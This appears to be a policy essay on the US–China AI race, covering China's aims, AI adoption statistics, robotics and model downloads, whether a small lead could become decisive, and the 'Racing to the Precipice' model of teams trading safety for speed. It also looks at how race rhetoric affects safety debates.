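A published plan is weak evidence of whether China is racing, since a government racing in secret wouldn't announce it. Chips and money are harder to hide. Transformer reports that China's government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Amazon, Google's parent company, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The American companies' plans average about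 nine times as much per company each year. However, Chinese companies are short of chips and capital, so their low spending doesn't prove low ambition. Chan also compares China's chipmaking effort to the Manhattan Project.

Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, say they want to build AGI. Their aims matter more than Beijing's for interpreting the lag between models. A company pursuing AGI and one that only wants to sell a good coding assistant will train similar models and compete for the same customers. Beijing's aims matter more for predicting whether the state would pay for a much larger effort.

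Those aims may be changing. In summer 2026, the heads of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to keep their models closed, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But there were reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models, which would make more sense if it had begun to see them as strategic assets.

The American government doesn't have a single goal either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", while David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. By Sacks's definition, both governments are competing for users. That contest has no finishing line, and a country that loses users can win them back.

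### Innovation and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that analysts pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he distinguishes a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world (innovation capacity) from its ability to spread them through its economy (diffusion capacity).

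Ding bases this on past industrial revolutions. In an interview for Kuo's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), he explained that in each one, several advanced economies competed to produce the main breakthroughs, and the country that put them to use in the most industries pulled ahead. It could do this because its schools and training programmes produced many ordinary engineers who could work with the new technology.

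China looks much weaker on Ding's indicators than on papers and patents. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to regulatory obstacles, a shortage of skills and the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies. This evidence is indirect, and a country that is slow to adopt one technology can be quick to adopt another, as China was with mobile payments.

More direct figures now exist, but they are inconsistent. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI from data on Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports that CNNIC, China's official internet statistics agency, counted 602 million users in December 2025. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed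 700 million* (2026) reports that the number had passed 700 million by June. For the United States, China Innovation Watch cites a survey from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Share using generative AI | Date | Population | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Early 2026 | Aged 15–64 | 16.4% | 31.3% |
| CNNIC | December 2025 | Everyone | 42.8% | |
| CNNIC | June 2026 | Everyone | Over 50% | |
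| St. Louis Fed | November 2025 | Working-age adults | | 54.6% |

China has roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64, so Microsoft's figure implies about 160 million users, about a quarter of CNNIC's December count. Microsoft probably misses many users. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that its coverage is limited in parts of China, and Microsoft's estimate for the United States in late 2025, 28.3%, was also about half the St. Louis Fed's. CNNIC, by contrast, counts anyone who used a generative AI product in the previous six months, even once.

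China Innovation Watch concludes from the December figures that China is behind the United States, but the figures describe different populations. CNNIC's percentage includes children and pensioners. If nine-tenths of the 602 million users were aged 15 to 64, the Chinese share of that age group would be about 56%, close to the American share. So China's rate of use could be half the American rate or about equal to it, depending on the source.

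Europe does well on this measure despite its weak position in models and patents. Microsoft puts France at 47.8%, the United Kingdom at 42.2% and Germany at 31.1%.

None of these figures measures use in production, which is what Ding considers important. In CNNIC's report, 76% of Chinese users turn to AI to answer questions, and someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who uses one to redesign a factory. Reports of adoption by organizations can mislead too. In early 2025, Chinese hospitals and local governments were reportedly adopting DeepSeek rapidly, often by buying "all-in-one machines" with a model already installed. *China's Compute Year in Review*, in Ding's ChinAI newsletter, relays a Chinese report that these machines were out of fashion within four months. Some ran only smaller, distilled models, and owners had trouble updating the software without new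 hardware.

Ding's distinction is also less clear for AI, because companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. A shortage of chips could therefore slow China's use of AI as well as its research.

### Robots and downloads

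China looks strongest in factories. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed there in 2024, more than half the world total and over eight times the American number. This is good evidence that Chinese manufacturers adopt automation quickly, but most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and use little modern AI.

Humanoid robots depend more on AI, and the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 of them in 2025. But production figures don't show whether the robots do useful work. A summary of research from Harvard reports that the city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in another robot maker, UBTECH, to help bring its robots into local car supply chains. Such support, like patent subsidies, can raise production before the robots are useful. Chan also notes that American companies lead in self-driving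 cars and in the AI models that control robots.

Chinese open-weight models have spread widely abroad. They have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models there that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

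Download counts and OpenRouter data are poor measures of use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated test can download the same model every day. OpenRouter's data exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its users are probably more willing than most to switch to a cheaper model. The Wire China reports that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, although open models make such comparisons difficult.

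Foreign use of Chinese models isn't the kind of diffusion that Ding says makes a country powerful, either. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. That gives Alibaba influence, but most of the productivity gain goes to Airbnb, an American company.

### Could a small lead become permanent?

Arriving first matters most if a lead of a few months could last. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the case for racing depends on several separate premises, including that AI could give a superpower this advantage.

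1. AI will eventually do most AI research.
2. The country that gets there first will then improve its AI much faster than its rival.
3. Its lead will grow until the rival can no longer catch up or resist.
4. Even a small lead at the right moment is therefore decisive.

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when AI makes its research five times as fast. In the seven months before the follower reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 35 months at the old pace, so the gap in capability becomes five times as large. But if the follower then speeds up by the same factor, it still reaches every level seven months after the leader.

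The lag grows if the leader gets a bigger boost, for example because it has more chips to run AI researchers on. If the leader's research becomes five times as fast and the follower's only 2.5 times, the follower needs two years to match the leader's first year of progress after the speed-up, and the lag grows from seven months to 19.

Recent data fit a steady lag better than a runaway lead. METR's time horizons now double every 3.6 months, down from every seven, yet most estimates of China's lag in 2026 are still between two and eight months. This is only weak evidence about the future, since AI has not yet taken over most AI research.

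If the lag stays constant, the leader has only that long to turn its advantage into a lasting one. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of a race what they would do with the time. If the United States builds AGI a year or two before China and then waits, China will have it too. To keep its lead permanently, the United States would have to stop China from catching up, and it isn't clear how it could.

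Knowledge also leaks between companies. The two Chinese models that reportedly drew on GPT-6 Astra came out six to seven weeks after it. Asia Society adds that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed almost every month in 2025. But a company that used its best model only for its own research would leak much less, so this reply is weakest in the situation the argument describes.

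Ding's work suggests another reply, that organizations adapt slowly. When AI research speeds up, training soldiers and building factories don't speed up as much, so a country could have far better models for seven months without becoming much more powerful. Cyberattacks are an exception, because software can carry them out with little change to the organization using it.

Winning the race might also harm the winner. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that developing AI quickly is not clearly in a country's self-interest. If nobody can control the resulting AI, building it first is no advantage.

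### When knowing the score raises the risk

Measuring the gap can itself change how developers behave. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. It assumes the following:

- There are n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
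- Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, from 0 to 1.

When μ is large, skill matters more than taking risks.

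If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. The leader therefore chooses the highest s at which overtaking doesn't pay:

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

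With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the chance falls to 20%.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible capabilities, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

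| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, ignorance is always safest because a team that knows nothing can't tell whether it is weak enough to need to gamble. Learning about rivals usually adds to the danger because two teams that discover they are close both have a reason to cut safety. The third row shows an exception, in which public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters less.

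Today's rankings give AI companies something between private and public information. They cover only released models, and their margins of error can be several months, but they show companies roughly who is close behind.

The leading American company's closest rival is usually another American company. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index. Under the model, a lead of several months over China does little to make the leader more careful while a domestic competitor is only weeks behind. A waiting period that applied to all American companies could change this, because none of them could then gain on the others by skipping it.

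Several of the model's assumptions fit today's industry badly. It assumes a single finish line and has companies choose a safety level only once, while real companies release models every few months and can add safeguards after something goes wrong. It assumes that all safety work slows development, although customers also want reliable products. It counts only disasters caused by the winner, but a trailing company with poor safeguards could cause one too.

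The model also leaves out agreements, which depend on information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. The model is therefore a poor argument for abolishing rankings. It does give good reason not to understate the gap, as headlines often do on the day a Chinese AI model is released.

### Calling it a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that an AI race, or even talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that the American view of China's aims is wrong. He calls the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

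A Transformer article that draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh describes how companies have used the idea of a race. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to argue for billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

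Officials have applied the same reasoning to safety. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to act as people intend. Hegseth was stating as policy the trade-off between speed and safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The rhetoric also affects debate in China. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, attended a conference in Shanghai in 2025, just as the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. One Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

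However, the idea of a race can be true even if a company has a stake in it, and the countries would still compete if everyone stopped using the word. Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, argues that neither country can risk conceding leadership, so the question is whether they can keep their rivalry from becoming a lasting technological rupture. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, with only financial and physical constraints. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about Beijing, the race between companies would continue.

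Rhetoric can matter even when competition is unavoidable, because it can influence how much each side fears the other's success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between two fully informed teams cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23% when μ is 2, even though both teams still want to win.
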